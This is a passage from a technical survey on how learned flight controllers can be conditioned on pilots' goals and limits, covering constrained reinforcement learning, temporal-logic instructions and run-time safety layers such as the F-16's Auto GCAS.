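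Retraining may not remove an unwanted goal either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They trained most of the agents in two stages, first on one object and then on another. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second.

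These tasks were small and artificial, and the agents in the maze experiments had no input that let a user state a goal, so the results don't show how often a goal-conditioned flight controller would fail this way. They do suggest the precaution of varying each directive independently of everything else the network can observe. In the example, that means setting minimum heights independently of the terrain.

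### Compared with the autopilot's commands

Conditioning a learned controller on goals and preferences lets pilots give it directives but does not guarantee that the aircraft will comply. The controller can accept the same small set of commands as an autopilot, since heading, speed and flight-path angle all work as inputs. The other properties of a dependable command are harder to achieve.

In *Improving the Continuity of Goal-Achievement Ability via Policy Self-Regularization*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a policy that can achieve one goal may fail at a neighbouring one. In their slides, they ask whether an aircraft that can turn right by 30° can also turn by 30.1°. They report that with common training methods, the success rate for goals close to an achievable one is typically below 60%. They raised the rate well above 60% by adding a training penalty that keeps the policy's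 behaviour similar for neighbouring goals. That is a real improvement, but a pilot turning a heading knob expects every heading to work.

An aircraft can also fail to hold a target even while that target remains set as the controller's input. In *VVC-Gym*, the success rate was 84% when the aircraft had to meet its target for one step, 45% for 20 steps, and 22% for 30 steps, or three seconds. In a related result, *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) found that a learned controller on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, recovered from a disturbance better than a classical one but settled with a larger lasting error.

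A goal-conditioned policy does not check whether an instruction is feasible. It outputs an action for any number it is given, including a crossing height the aircraft cannot reach. A universal value function could provide a warning, because a low V(s, g) predicts a poor result. But the value function comes from the same training as the policy, so it may be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations.

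A display showing that the controller has accepted an input is also weaker evidence that the controller will use it. The display can confirm that 9,000 ft has reached the network, but not that the network's output depends on it. Engineers could test this by changing only that input and comparing the resulting flights, but a finite set of tests can't cover every descent.

For a pilot to be able to disengage the controller immediately, the disconnect has to be outside the network. Limits that must always hold may also need a system outside the network to enforce them. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) note in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* that engineers often put a supervising system around learned controllers because the controllers' safety is difficult to guarantee or verify.

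## Does constrained reinforcement learning keep a limit the pilot sets?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of harm within a limit. The usual methods enforce the limit only on average over many flights, so they don't ensure that the aircraft keeps to the 9,000 ft minimum the captain has set for this flight.

### A limit as a budget

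A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward. A constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a cost for unwanted events and a budget for the total cost. In the descent, the cost might be 1 each time the aircraft drops below 9,000 ft. The task is then to

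maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, d is the budget, and E means the average over all the flights the policy might make. With d = 0.1, the policy may average one violation in every ten flights. A task with several limits has a separate cost and budget for each.

Measuring violations separately from reward means that designers don't have to decide in advance how many minutes of delay a violation is worth. If they instead deducted a fixed penalty from the reward, the policy could learn to break the limit whenever a shortcut earned more than the penalty.

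Many versions of constrained reinforcement learning discount future costs just as they discount future rewards, so a violation late in a long descent might hardly count towards the budget. To prevent this, designers need to set the discount factor γ very close to 1 or leave costs undiscounted.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve this problem is to put a price on violations and adjust it during training. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, give the combined score as

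total reward − λ × (total cost − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy and correcting the price:

1. Train the policy on reward − λ × cost.
2. Measure the cost C of the resulting flights.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(C − d), or with zero if that is negative. The constant α sets how fast the price changes.
4. Repeat.

Suppose that dipping below 9,000 ft once saves time worth 2 points of reward, that d = 0.1 and α = 0.5, and that the policy adapts fully after each change in λ. At λ = 0 the aircraft dips on every flight, so C = 1 and λ rises by 0.45. After five such updates λ is 2.25, which is more than the 2 points gained, so the aircraft stops dipping. C is then 0, and λ falls by 0.05 per update until it drops below 2 and the aircraft starts dipping again. From then on it dips in one training round out of ten, which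 is exactly the rate that d allows.

Real policies change more gradually than this, but the example shows that the best policy can include violations. A policy that used its whole budget would score 0.2 points more per flight than one that never dipped. Girstl and colleagues note that, given unlimited data, the method converges to the best policy that meets the budget. In the example, that policy breaks the captain's limit on every tenth flight.

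### What an average allows

Two policies can both meet the budget with an average of 0.1 violations per flight, yet a pilot would regard them very differently. Under policy A, the aircraft goes below the limit once in every tenth flight. Under policy B, it makes 99 flights without a violation and goes below the limit ten times in the hundredth.

Researchers use other kinds of constraint to tell such policies apart. A chance constraint caps the probability that a flight contains any violation. A zero-cost constraint requires that probability to be zero. A worst-case constraint requires the aircraft to stay within the limit under every disturbance in a stated set, such as all winds up to 60 knots, however unlikely.

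| Constraint | Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average of at most 0.1 violations per flight | meets it | meets it |
| Chance | violations in at most 5% of flights | fails (10%) | meets it (1%) |
| Zero-cost | violations with probability zero | fails | fails |
| Worst-case | no violation under any disturbance in the set | fails | fails |

An expected constraint puts some limit on the chance of a violation. If each violation counts as 1 and the expected total per flight can be at most 0.1, at most 10% of flights can contain a violation. A chance constraint more strictly limits how often violations occur but not how severe they are, so policy B satisfies it even though B's one bad flight is ten times worse than any of A's.

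The captain's minimum is a hard constraint, which means it must hold at every moment of every flight. Zero-cost and worst-case constraints come closest to this, but both depend on what the designers considered. A zero-cost constraint covers only the conditions the simulator can produce, and a worst-case constraint covers only the chosen set of disturbances. If that set includes winds only up to 60 knots, the constraint doesn't guarantee the minimum in a 70-knot wind.

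In real experiments too, one policy can have a lower average cost than another but complete fewer episodes without a violation. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compares training methods on several tasks, including driving. In one driving task, an existing method had an average cost of 27 and completed 91% of episodes without a violation, while another had an average cost of 18 but completed only 81% without one. Anyone choosing by average cost alone would have picked the policy that broke the limit in more episodes, although the results varied too much between training runs to show which method is better.

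### Training for zero violations

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning allows some violations, up to a set budget. Wagner and colleagues cite a budget of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. They argue that a positive budget suits gradual effects such as battery use or wear, but not collisions. When they raised the budget for existing methods from 0 to 15, the methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward.

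Setting d to zero could, in principle, let a method that limits average cost enforce a hard limit. Costs can't be negative, so if their average is zero, violations have probability zero. In practice, this is difficult for model-free methods, which learn by trial and error without a model of how the system moves.

When d is zero, λ can never decrease, because the update adds α(C − d), which is never negative. Early in training, when the policy still flies badly, frequent violations may raise λ so much that the policy learns to avoid the task. If λ starts low and rises slowly, the policy may still be unsafe when training ends.

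Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a well-known alternative from 2017, has a different problem. Each update chooses the highest-reward nearby policy that meets the limit. If there is none, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Suppose a short route crosses the ridge and a long one goes round it, and an untrained policy sometimes drops too low on the short route. The policy could learn to stay higher there, but if avoiding the ridge reduces cost faster, it may never learn to cross safely. Wagner and colleagues use a two-decision example to prove that CPO can get stuck in this way.

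Violations also become rare as a policy improves, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. If a policy breaks the limit once in 10,000 flights and each update uses 100 flights, about 99 updates in 100 will contain no violation.

To address CPO's problem, SB-TRPO estimates at each step how much a small change to the policy could reduce the cost, and requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction (75% in the main experiments). The rest of the change can go towards earning reward. Wagner and colleagues compared it with ten existing methods, all with a budget of zero. The table shows results for three of the seven tasks. The percentage is the share of episodes without a violation, and the number after it is the "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

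| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Car Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99%, 7.5 | 68%, 1.6 | 66%, 1.4 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 86%, 7.5 | 47%, 1.3 | 45%, 1.2 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 81%, 11 | 79%, 0.09 | 75%, 0.23 |
| CPO | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, −1.3 | 82%, −0.73 |

PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that limit how far the policy can change in one update. SB-TRPO balances safety and task performance better than the other methods, since those that were safer on the two harder tasks hardly did the tasks. But it still broke a limit in about one in three episodes on those tasks, after training for 20 million time steps with a budget that allowed no violations.

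It did much better on the two speed-limit tasks, staying within the limit in 100% and 98% of episodes. This is encouraging because a speed limit is more like a pilot's altitude limit than a field of obstacles is. However, the limit was the same throughout training, and the figures come from the last 50 episodes of each of five runs. Even 250 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of about 1%, which is far too high for an airliner. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use, such as a separate component that checks or alters the policy's actions.

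### Changing the budget without retraining

All of these methods train a policy for one budget, so a pilot who wanted a different budget would need a different policy. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that conditioning a single policy on the budget, by supplying it as an extra input, worked poorly on its own. They developed a method called CCPO to improve it.

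CCPO learns to predict future reward and cost in a form that separates the effect of the budget from that of the situation and action. This lets it estimate reward and cost for budgets it never used to collect data. It uses these estimates to calculate the best actions under many budgets, then trains a single policy to imitate them.

Yao and colleagues collected data with limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested their method, CCPO, with 13 limits from 10 to 70. In a task where a simulated drone had to fly fast between two boundaries, CCPO exceeded the limit by an average of 0.23. Two standard methods that took the limit as an extra input exceeded it by 8.7 and 11.3. With a four-legged robot, however, CCPO exceeded the limit by 3.1 on average, while a simple blend of separately trained policies exceeded it by 0.2.

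*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several budgets at once. Its policy learns from recorded data and takes as inputs a target for future reward and the remaining budget for each cost. If a robot has used 5 of a budget of 20, the input is 15. An ambitious reward target can lead the policy to exceed a budget, so a separate network for each budget estimates how much reward is realistic with the amount that remains. Another network sets the weight of each estimate, and the policy uses the combined target to choose actions.

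CORMA was tested on nine simulated tasks, each with three constraints that covered collisions or boundaries, going too fast, and going too slowly. The combinations of budgets were new to the policy. In every task, all three constraints stayed within budget on average, with the highest at 94% to 99% of its budget. A comparable method based on a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached 142% to 250%. CORMA's reward score was slightly lower, at 82.4 out of 100 against 85.2.

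However, the new budgets were all within 5% of a combination in the training data (taking the root-mean-square difference across the three budgets). Ni and colleagues also tested changes of 10% to 15%, which they called severe. CORMA stayed within its budgets there too, but they showed these results for only one drone task, and a pilot who halves an allowance changes it by 50%.

CORMA also exceeded some budgets it had trained on. It stayed within budget in 26 of 30 combinations of task and budget. The four failures were all in tasks with three constraints, and they exceeded the budget by 1% to 9%. These figures are averages too, so when the average is 99% of the budget, some episodes probably exceed it, unless the cost hardly varies between episodes.

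### When the pilot changes what counts as a violation

Some of a pilot's limits are budgets. If the captain says to use no more than 800 kg of fuel, the fuel burned counts against that budget, and CORMA's running allowance is a natural way to represent what is left.

Changing the pilot's minimum height alters the cost function but not the budget. If she raises it from 9,000 to 11,000 ft, the budget is still zero violations, but flying at 10,000 ft now counts as one. A policy that accepts only new budgets has no input for this change. Designers could add the minimum height as an input and calculate the cost from it during training. This would cover the limits they anticipated, but with the same weaknesses as any other goal input. They would find it harder to prepare for a request to avoid an irregular block of airspace that a controller has just closed.

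Girstl and colleagues designed SafeDSR for such changes. It uses a successor representation, which predicts how often the system will visit each state after a given action. Suppose a left turn would lead to about three minutes in area X and five in area Y. If X is closed and each minute there adds 1 to the cost, the turn has a predicted cost of 3. If the closure moves to Y, the predicted cost becomes 5, and the policy doesn't need to relearn where the turn leads. SafeDSR applies the successor representation to features that a neural network extracts from each state and action, so adapting to a new cost can mean retraining only the weights that turn features into costs.

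They demonstrated it with an agent that moved around a two-dimensional map and incurred a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden area. They trained the agent with a diamond-shaped area, then switched to a square. After they retrained only the reward and cost weights, the agent's paths shifted to avoid the new area. It also found a route when they reversed the map and it had to cross places it had learned to avoid. It generally did better if its feature network had already received random observations from the whole map, because otherwise it had little information about the places that had been forbidden.

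In this very simple test, the agent had four possible moves and a budget of 5, so it could take five steps in the forbidden area and still count as safe. Girstl and colleagues say that successor representations are hard to scale to complex environments, and that their method would need changes to handle continuous actions such as control movements. The predictions also depend on the policy in use when the network learned them. If the new limit requires a very different route, the whole network may need retraining.

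A further problem with retraining on an aircraft is that the assistant would have to change its weights during the flight, and no engineer would have tested the resulting controller. The assistant might not need to fly through the new area to learn which heights are violations, though, because the captain's limit already defines them.

### What the guarantees assume

CORMA comes with a mathematical guarantee for new budgets. It compares the learned policy with the best policy that meets all of them, and bounds the difference in their average total cost:

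difference ≤ 2c_max × [T(ε₀ + ε_π) + ½T(T − 1)(ε_C + ε_R + ε_π)]

Here T is the number of steps and c_max is the largest cost possible in one step. Each ε limits how far the learned system departs from the ideal one in its starting conditions (ε₀), choice of actions (ε_π), remaining allowances (ε_C, summed over the constraints) or reward target (ε_R).

The bound grows with the square of the flight's length. For a 20-minute descent with one step per second, three constraints and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the bound is about 7,200 if every departure is at most 0.001. That is useless because the flight has only 1,200 steps in which to incur a cost. Each departure would have to be smaller than about 0.00000014 for the bound to fall below one violation.

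The larger problem is that the theorem assumes these departures are small without proving it. It assumes that the learned policy chooses almost the same actions as the ideal one in every situation, including under the new budgets, which is most of what a pilot would want proved. It also assumes that the aircraft responds to actions exactly as it did in the training data, and that some policy can meet all the budgets.

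CCPO's guarantee limits how far the average cost can exceed a new budget, at a chosen level of confidence. It applies to budgets between the lowest and highest used in training, and it assumes that the training budgets are evenly spaced and that predicted costs vary with the budget in a smooth, simple way. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of SB-TRPO converges to zero cost whenever a zero-cost policy exists. The proof requires a finite number of states and exact updates, but an aircraft's height and speed vary continuously, and training can only estimate the updates. The proof also assumes that the limit stays the same throughout training.

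A new fuel allowance within the trained range could roughly meet the assumptions behind CCPO and CORMA, though the guarantee would still apply only to an average. A new minimum height would not, unless the designers had made height an input and trained the policy on a wide range of values. If the captain sets a minimum of 11,000 ft when the aircraft is at 10,000 ft, no policy can avoid a violation, so the ideal policy in CORMA's theorem doesn't exist. Pilots also tend to set new limits when something unexpected happens, such as conflicting traffic or ice on the wings. Those flights are the most likely to fall outside the training distribution, which is the range of situations and directives used in training.

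## Can a pilot's instruction be written as a logical formula that a policy follows?

In simulation, policies can follow instructions written as logical formulas that did not appear in training, including formulas that combine goals with limits. They still violate some of these formulas, and most of the tests used simple simulated robots, not aircraft.

Logical formulas suit pilots' instructions because much of an instruction's meaning depends on order and timing. The captain's 9,000 ft minimum, for example, applies until the aircraft is past the ridge, and a cost budget does not easily express "until".

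### Writing instructions in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 to reason about computer programs. An LTL formula starts from simple statements that are either true or false at each moment, such as "the aircraft is past the ridge". It combines them using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators, mainly these:

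- **always** p, or G p: p is true now and at every later moment
- **eventually** p, or F p: p is true now or at some later moment
- p **until** q, or p U q: q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that

LTL has no clock. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies the same operators to measured quantities and adds time bounds. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a goal within five seconds and stay in a safe region throughout:

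F[0,5] goal and G[0,5] safe

Three of the captain's directives could look like this, where h is height:

| Directive | Formula |
|---|---|
| Stay at or above 9,000 ft until past the ridge | (h ≥ 9,000) U past |
| Make no left turn for the next two minutes | G[0,2 min] not left |
| Land at the new airport within 40 minutes | F[0,40 min] landed |

Joining the three with "and" gives a single formula for the rest of the flight. Writing the veto as a formula also makes clear how long it lasts. "G not left" would ban left turns for the whole flight, while "(not left) U clear" would ban them until the traffic has gone.

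The request for a smoother ride is harder to express. A formula can cap roughness at a chosen value, but it can't ask for the smoothest route available, because a preference only ranks flights. (A pilot in a busy descent wouldn't type formulas at all, so software would have to produce them from speech or panel settings.)

### Scoring a flight against a formula

STL also provides a robustness score, which measures how strongly a flight satisfies or violates a formula. The score for "always" is the smallest margin at any moment, and the score for "eventually" is the largest. When "and" joins two formulas, the combined score is the lower of the two.

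Suppose a waypoint marks the far side of the ridge, and the aircraft's heights before it are 9,800, 9,400 and 9,150 ft. The margins above 9,000 ft are 800, 400 and 150 ft, so the flight's score is the smallest margin, +150. If the aircraft also dips once to 8,900 ft, the score falls to −100. This calculation treats "past the waypoint" as simply true or false. If the distance past the waypoint also counted, calculating the score would involve comparing feet with miles, and the result would depend on the units.

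A score is more useful than a pass or fail when a program has to choose between flights, because a flight that scores +150 has more room for error than one that scores +10. But the score reflects only the worst moment, so a flight that spends one second at 8,900 ft scores −100, the same as one that spends ten minutes there.

### How a policy follows a formula

The right action under a formula can depend on what has already happened. Whether the captain's aircraft violates the formula at 7,000 ft depends on whether it has passed the ridge. An ordinary policy that uses only the current observation may not be able to distinguish the two cases.

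Researchers solve this by converting the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states that tracks progress. The minimum-height formula needs three:

- **waiting**: the aircraft has stayed high enough but has not passed the ridge
- **satisfied**: it has passed the ridge without going too low
- **failed**: it went below 9,000 ft first

At each time step, a labelling function lists which statements are true of the current observation, and the program uses that list to update the automaton's state. While the automaton is in the waiting state, the policy has to make "past the ridge" true while keeping "below 9,000 ft" false. Some instructions, such as flying a holding pattern, never finish. For these, researchers use a Büchi automaton, which counts a run as successful if it keeps returning to an accepting state forever.

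Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, trained a policy on random sequences of things to reach and avoid. Given a new formula, their program works as follows:

1. It builds the automaton and finds the paths through it that would satisfy the formula.
2. It converts each path into a sequence of things to reach and avoid.
3. It uses the policy's value function to choose the most promising sequence.
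4. It feeds that sequence to the policy until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

The formula can therefore be new even though the policy has practised most of its parts.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, gave the policy only the current step. For the things to avoid, their method estimates the worst violation that will occur from the current state onwards and trains the policy to keep it at or below zero, whereas most constrained reinforcement learning limits the average total cost. Limiting the worst violation is closer to what a pilot means by a minimum height, although the estimate is itself learned and can be wrong.

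### Results on unfamiliar formulas

Guo and colleagues tested both methods in two simulated environments. One was a 7 × 7 grid of letters. In the other, a robot steered between coloured zones that it sensed with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One formula required the robot to avoid green until it reached blue or magenta, then to keep avoiding green until it reached yellow. The table gives the average success rate, then the share of runs that violated the formula. The remaining runs ran out of time.

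| Formulas not seen in training | DeepLTL | One subgoal at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, four simpler formulas | 87%, 0% | 98%, 0% |
| Letter grid, four harder formulas | 76%, 1% | 95%, 0% |
| Coloured zones, four simpler formulas | 91%, 4% | 99%, 1% |
| Coloured zones, four harder formulas | 87%, 3% | 98%, 1% |

The difference was larger on tasks that never finish. The robot had to keep visiting some zones, or stay in one, while always avoiding others. Runs lasted ten times as long as in training. In the coloured-zone environment, the robot entered a forbidden zone in 13% to 39% of runs with DeepLTL and 3% to 7% with the newer method. A policy that rarely breaks a limit in a short test can break it much more often over a long flight.

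When a policy considers only the current step of an instruction, the easiest way to complete that step can make a later one impossible. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* by making all the green zones disappear once the robot entered a purple one. On three tasks that required planning ahead, the one-step method succeeded in 49% to 65% of runs, DeepLTL in 78% to 89%, and their own method, StructLTL, in 92% to 94%. A similar problem can arise during a descent, when flying to a distant waypoint can use the fuel needed to reach another airport.

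StructLTL describes each step with a short logical expression, such as "carrying a crate and in region B", and lets the policy take later steps into account. In a simulated warehouse, it succeeded in 84% to 97% of runs on five tasks with complicated combinations of conditions, while DeepLTL succeeded in 52% to 67%. After training on combinations of at most two conditions, StructLTL had success rates of 77% to 97% on combinations of three. Jackermeier and colleagues report that StructLTL's violation rates were generally lower than those of the other methods.

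These tests used LTL, so none of the formulas had a deadline. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) extended the approach to STL in *TGPO* by splitting a formula into timed subgoals and limits that hold throughout. Their program tries several ways of dividing the available time between the subgoals and runs the most promising one.

New formulas also have to resemble the training formulas in some respects. *Logic-VLA* (2026) targets unseen formulas from the same distribution as its training formulas. *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (2026) notes that existing methods often assume a fixed map, which limits how well they handle moving obstacles. An air traffic controller who closes a block of airspace changes the map in this way.

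### An early aviation case

*Follow The Rules* (Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) applied STL to light aircraft at an airfield without a control tower. Pilots there are expected to fly a rectangular traffic pattern. They fly the downwind leg parallel to the runway, opposite the landing direction and 1,000 ft above the ground, then turn onto the base leg and line up to land. Pilots vary in how they do this, so a policy that only copies them also copies their deviations.

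The researchers trained a policy to imitate pilots, using 111 days of recorded traffic at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport. It takes the last 11 seconds of flight and a goal, and predicts the next 20 seconds. A tree search then simulates sequences of manoeuvres from a library of 30. It favours those that the imitation policy considers likely, that pass through places where real aircraft often fly, and that have a high robustness score. The landing formula is

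F(downwind and F(base and F G final))

which means that the aircraft eventually flies the downwind leg, later the base leg, and finally enters the final approach area and stays there.

Across 100 random pairs of starting points and goals, the formula raised the share of simulated flights that reached their goal from 10% to 70%. The average STL score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 to 0.8. With the formula, take-offs succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, but the success rate for landings ranged from 30% for aircraft arriving from the east to 80% for those arriving from the south.

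The take-off formula requires only that the aircraft eventually reach its goal. Much of the improvement in take-offs therefore comes from better guidance towards the goal rather than better compliance with traffic rules. The landing scores, which rose from 0.2–0.7 to 0.8–0.9, are stronger evidence that compliance improved. The simulator did not include wind. Aloor and colleagues say that their method favours compliance but does not guarantee it.

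Their design is still a promising way to let pilots direct the automation because the formula is outside the neural network. The search applies the formula during the flight, so in principle a pilot could change it without anyone retraining the policy. They point out that methods that build the formula into training can't handle later changes to it. But they selected one formula for each flight and didn't test changing it mid-flight.

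### Learning rules from aviation data

A pilot can't be expected to write a formula for every standing rule of airport operations. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learns such rules from 300 reports of safety violations and from recordings of normal traffic on airport surfaces. A language model extracts facts from the reports, such as which aircraft was landing on which runway, and a vision-language model does the same for images of normal traffic. A logic program then searches for rules that cover the violations but none of the normal scenes. It discards data that would make such rules impossible to find, and later removes rules that cover few violations.

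The result was 15 readable rules. Under one rule, there is a collision risk if one aircraft crosses a runway while another is landing on it. Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 scenarios containing 44 dangerous pairs of aircraft and 44 safe ones. The rules raised no false alarms and caught 88.6% of the dangerous pairs, missing five. With only 10 reports, the rules caught 36.4%.

The rules missed five dangerous pairs in 44, which is too many for them to serve as the only protection, but they could help experts draft a rule set. The test used correct, hand-labelled facts, so it doesn't show how the rules would perform with errors in the sensor data. Experts chose the 13 predicates (the basic statements available to the rules). The rules describe a single moment and can't express conditions such as "until" or "within two minutes".

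### Three ways to get the wrong flight

An aircraft can do something the captain didn't want because the formula misstates her intent. The formula (h ≥ 9,000) U past stops applying once the aircraft has passed the ridge. If the crew then abandons the landing and turns back towards the ridge at 7,000 ft, the formula is still satisfied. It also has the opposite fault. If the captain diverts before reaching the ridge, "past" never becomes true, so the formula fails even though the flight was safe. A better version is

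G(near the ridge → h ≥ 9,000)

which requires at least 9,000 ft whenever the aircraft is near the ridge. The landing formula in *Follow The Rules* has a similar gap, because it requires the legs in order but doesn't forbid an aircraft from crossing the final approach area first. Guo and colleagues warn that poorly constructed formulas can lead to unsafe behaviour.

The sensors can also mislabel the situation even when the formula is right. An altimeter set to a pressure 10 hectopascals too high reads roughly 270 ft too high. An aircraft that appears to be at 9,150 ft is actually at about 8,880 ft, so the program calculates a score of +150 when the true score is −120. Jackermeier and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and earlier ones, which all assume a correct labelling function.

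Finally, the policy can break a correct formula even with correct labels. The violation rates above measure only this kind of failure, so they are weak evidence of how often a real flight would deviate from what its pilot wanted. A safety filter could prevent some of these violations, but if it uses the same formula and sensors, errors in either will affect it too.

### Impossible formulas

Some formulas contradict themselves. If the captain asks the aircraft to always stay above 9,000 ft and eventually be below 8,000 ft, no flight can comply. Software can detect this before acting, because the formula's automaton has no path to success. But the software needs a rule that the aircraft can't be above 9,000 ft and below 8,000 ft at the same time, since LTL on its own treats the two conditions as unrelated.

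Other formulas are consistent but infeasible for the aircraft in current conditions, such as one requiring a crossing height it can't reach with a tailwind. Guo and colleagues note that, without a model of the environment, it is generally impossible to know in advance whether a formula can be satisfied. In one test, they told a robot to avoid yellow zones until it was either in blue and green zones at once or in a magenta zone. The blue and green zones didn't overlap, and policies trained with other methods tended to get stuck trying to reach both. Guo and colleagues' program switched to the magenta zone after a time limit and sent the robot there.

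The time limit is the longest time that any subgoal took in training, plus a margin. If the longest time were 10 minutes and the margin 20%, a captain would wait 12 minutes before the assistant tried something else, by which time the descent might be over. The program reports failure when no alternatives are left. This doesn't prove that the formula was impossible to satisfy, because an earlier choice may have ruled out a solution.

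### Editing a formula in flight

Changing a formula doesn't require retraining if the policy was already trained on the statements in it. The captain could replace "eventually land at A" with "eventually land at B" if both airports were in training. Raising her minimum from 9,000 to 11,000 ft may require retraining, because it creates a new basic statement, "at or above 11,000 ft", even though the formula's structure stays the same. The LTL policies described above work with a fixed set of statements, although Jackermeier and colleagues mention separate work on statements with adjustable parameters.

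If the aircraft is at 10,000 ft when she makes this change, the new formula fails immediately. The automaton has no next step to give the policy. The robustness score doesn't help either, because the worst margin is already −1,000 ft and climbing can't improve it. The captain presumably wants the aircraft to climb and then stay high, which needs a different formula:

F[0,2 min] ((h ≥ 11,000) U past)

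Editing an instruction mid-flight can also erase the record of completed goals. Suppose the instruction is to cross waypoint A, then B, then land, and the captain replaces B with C after crossing A. An automaton built from the new instruction starts from the beginning, so it would first send the aircraft back to A. The program could replay the flight so far through the new automaton, but it might then count earlier heights as violations of a limit that didn't exist at the time. A sensible rule would be to carry over completed goals and apply new limits only from the moment of the edit. The program should also keep any limits the captain didn't mention, or changing a waypoint could delete the minimum height.

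In an earlier workshop version of the StructLTL paper, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) recalculate the policy's next steps when an outside event moves the automaton to a different state. A pilot's edit is a bigger change because it replaces the automaton itself. Guo and colleagues give the policy a new subgoal during a training run only after it has completed the previous one, so it never practises a change partway through a subgoal.

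## Can a separate safety layer enforce limits on a learned controller?

A separate safety layer can enforce limits such as a minimum height on a learned controller, provided the aircraft can still stay within them when the pilot sets them. The layer doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers don't have to predict everything a neural network might do. However, in the 2024 flight tests of one such layer on a fighter jet, a human pilot supplied the commands rather than a learned controller.

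In run-time assurance, a simpler component that engineers can check thoroughly monitors a complex controller during flight and intervenes when the aircraft is about to break a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers don't have to verify the safety component again each time they change the main controller. It also warns that the component should add to confidence in the main controller, not substitute for that confidence.

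### Switching to a backup manoeuvre

The simplest design switches between two controllers. The main one flies the aircraft until the monitor detects danger, and then a backup controller takes over completely. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter works this way, with a human pilot as the main controller. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the two meet, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It hands control back to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

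Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 ft to less than 8,000 ft in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

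The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. For example, it must not start a recovery during landing or refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then have no protection.

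To decide when Auto GCAS should act, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and to pull up when they felt they had to. They measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would have scraped the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS starts a recovery with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the system doesn't interfere.

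Switching to a backup controller is less suitable for a limit that an aircraft may fly close to for several minutes. The change of command can be abrupt, and if the main controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may head straight back towards the limit and trigger another switch. Designers can keep the backup controller in charge until some further condition is met, but this takes control away from the main controller for longer.

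### Safe sets and forward invariance

An aircraft can be within a limit and still be unsafe, because it can no longer avoid breaking that limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can't stop in time. They call all the states that meet the limit now the constraint set. The safe set contains only the states from which the system can keep meeting the limit.

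For the captain's minimum height, let x be the aircraft's state (its height, speed, pitch and so on), H its height and H_min the minimum. Let L(x) be the height the aircraft would lose while levelling off as hard as it is allowed to. Then:

- constraint set: H ≥ H_min
- safe set S: H − H_min − L(x) ≥ 0

If the minimum altitude is 9,000 ft, an aircraft at 9,100 ft is in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set if it would lose 200 ft while levelling off, because it would drop below the minimum.

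A set is forward invariant under a controller if the aircraft, once inside the set, stays inside for as long as that controller flies it. In symbols,

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every t ≥ 0

This guarantee is what a hard constraint requires, but it depends on a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves and does not apply if the aircraft starts outside the set.

### Changing a command as little as possible

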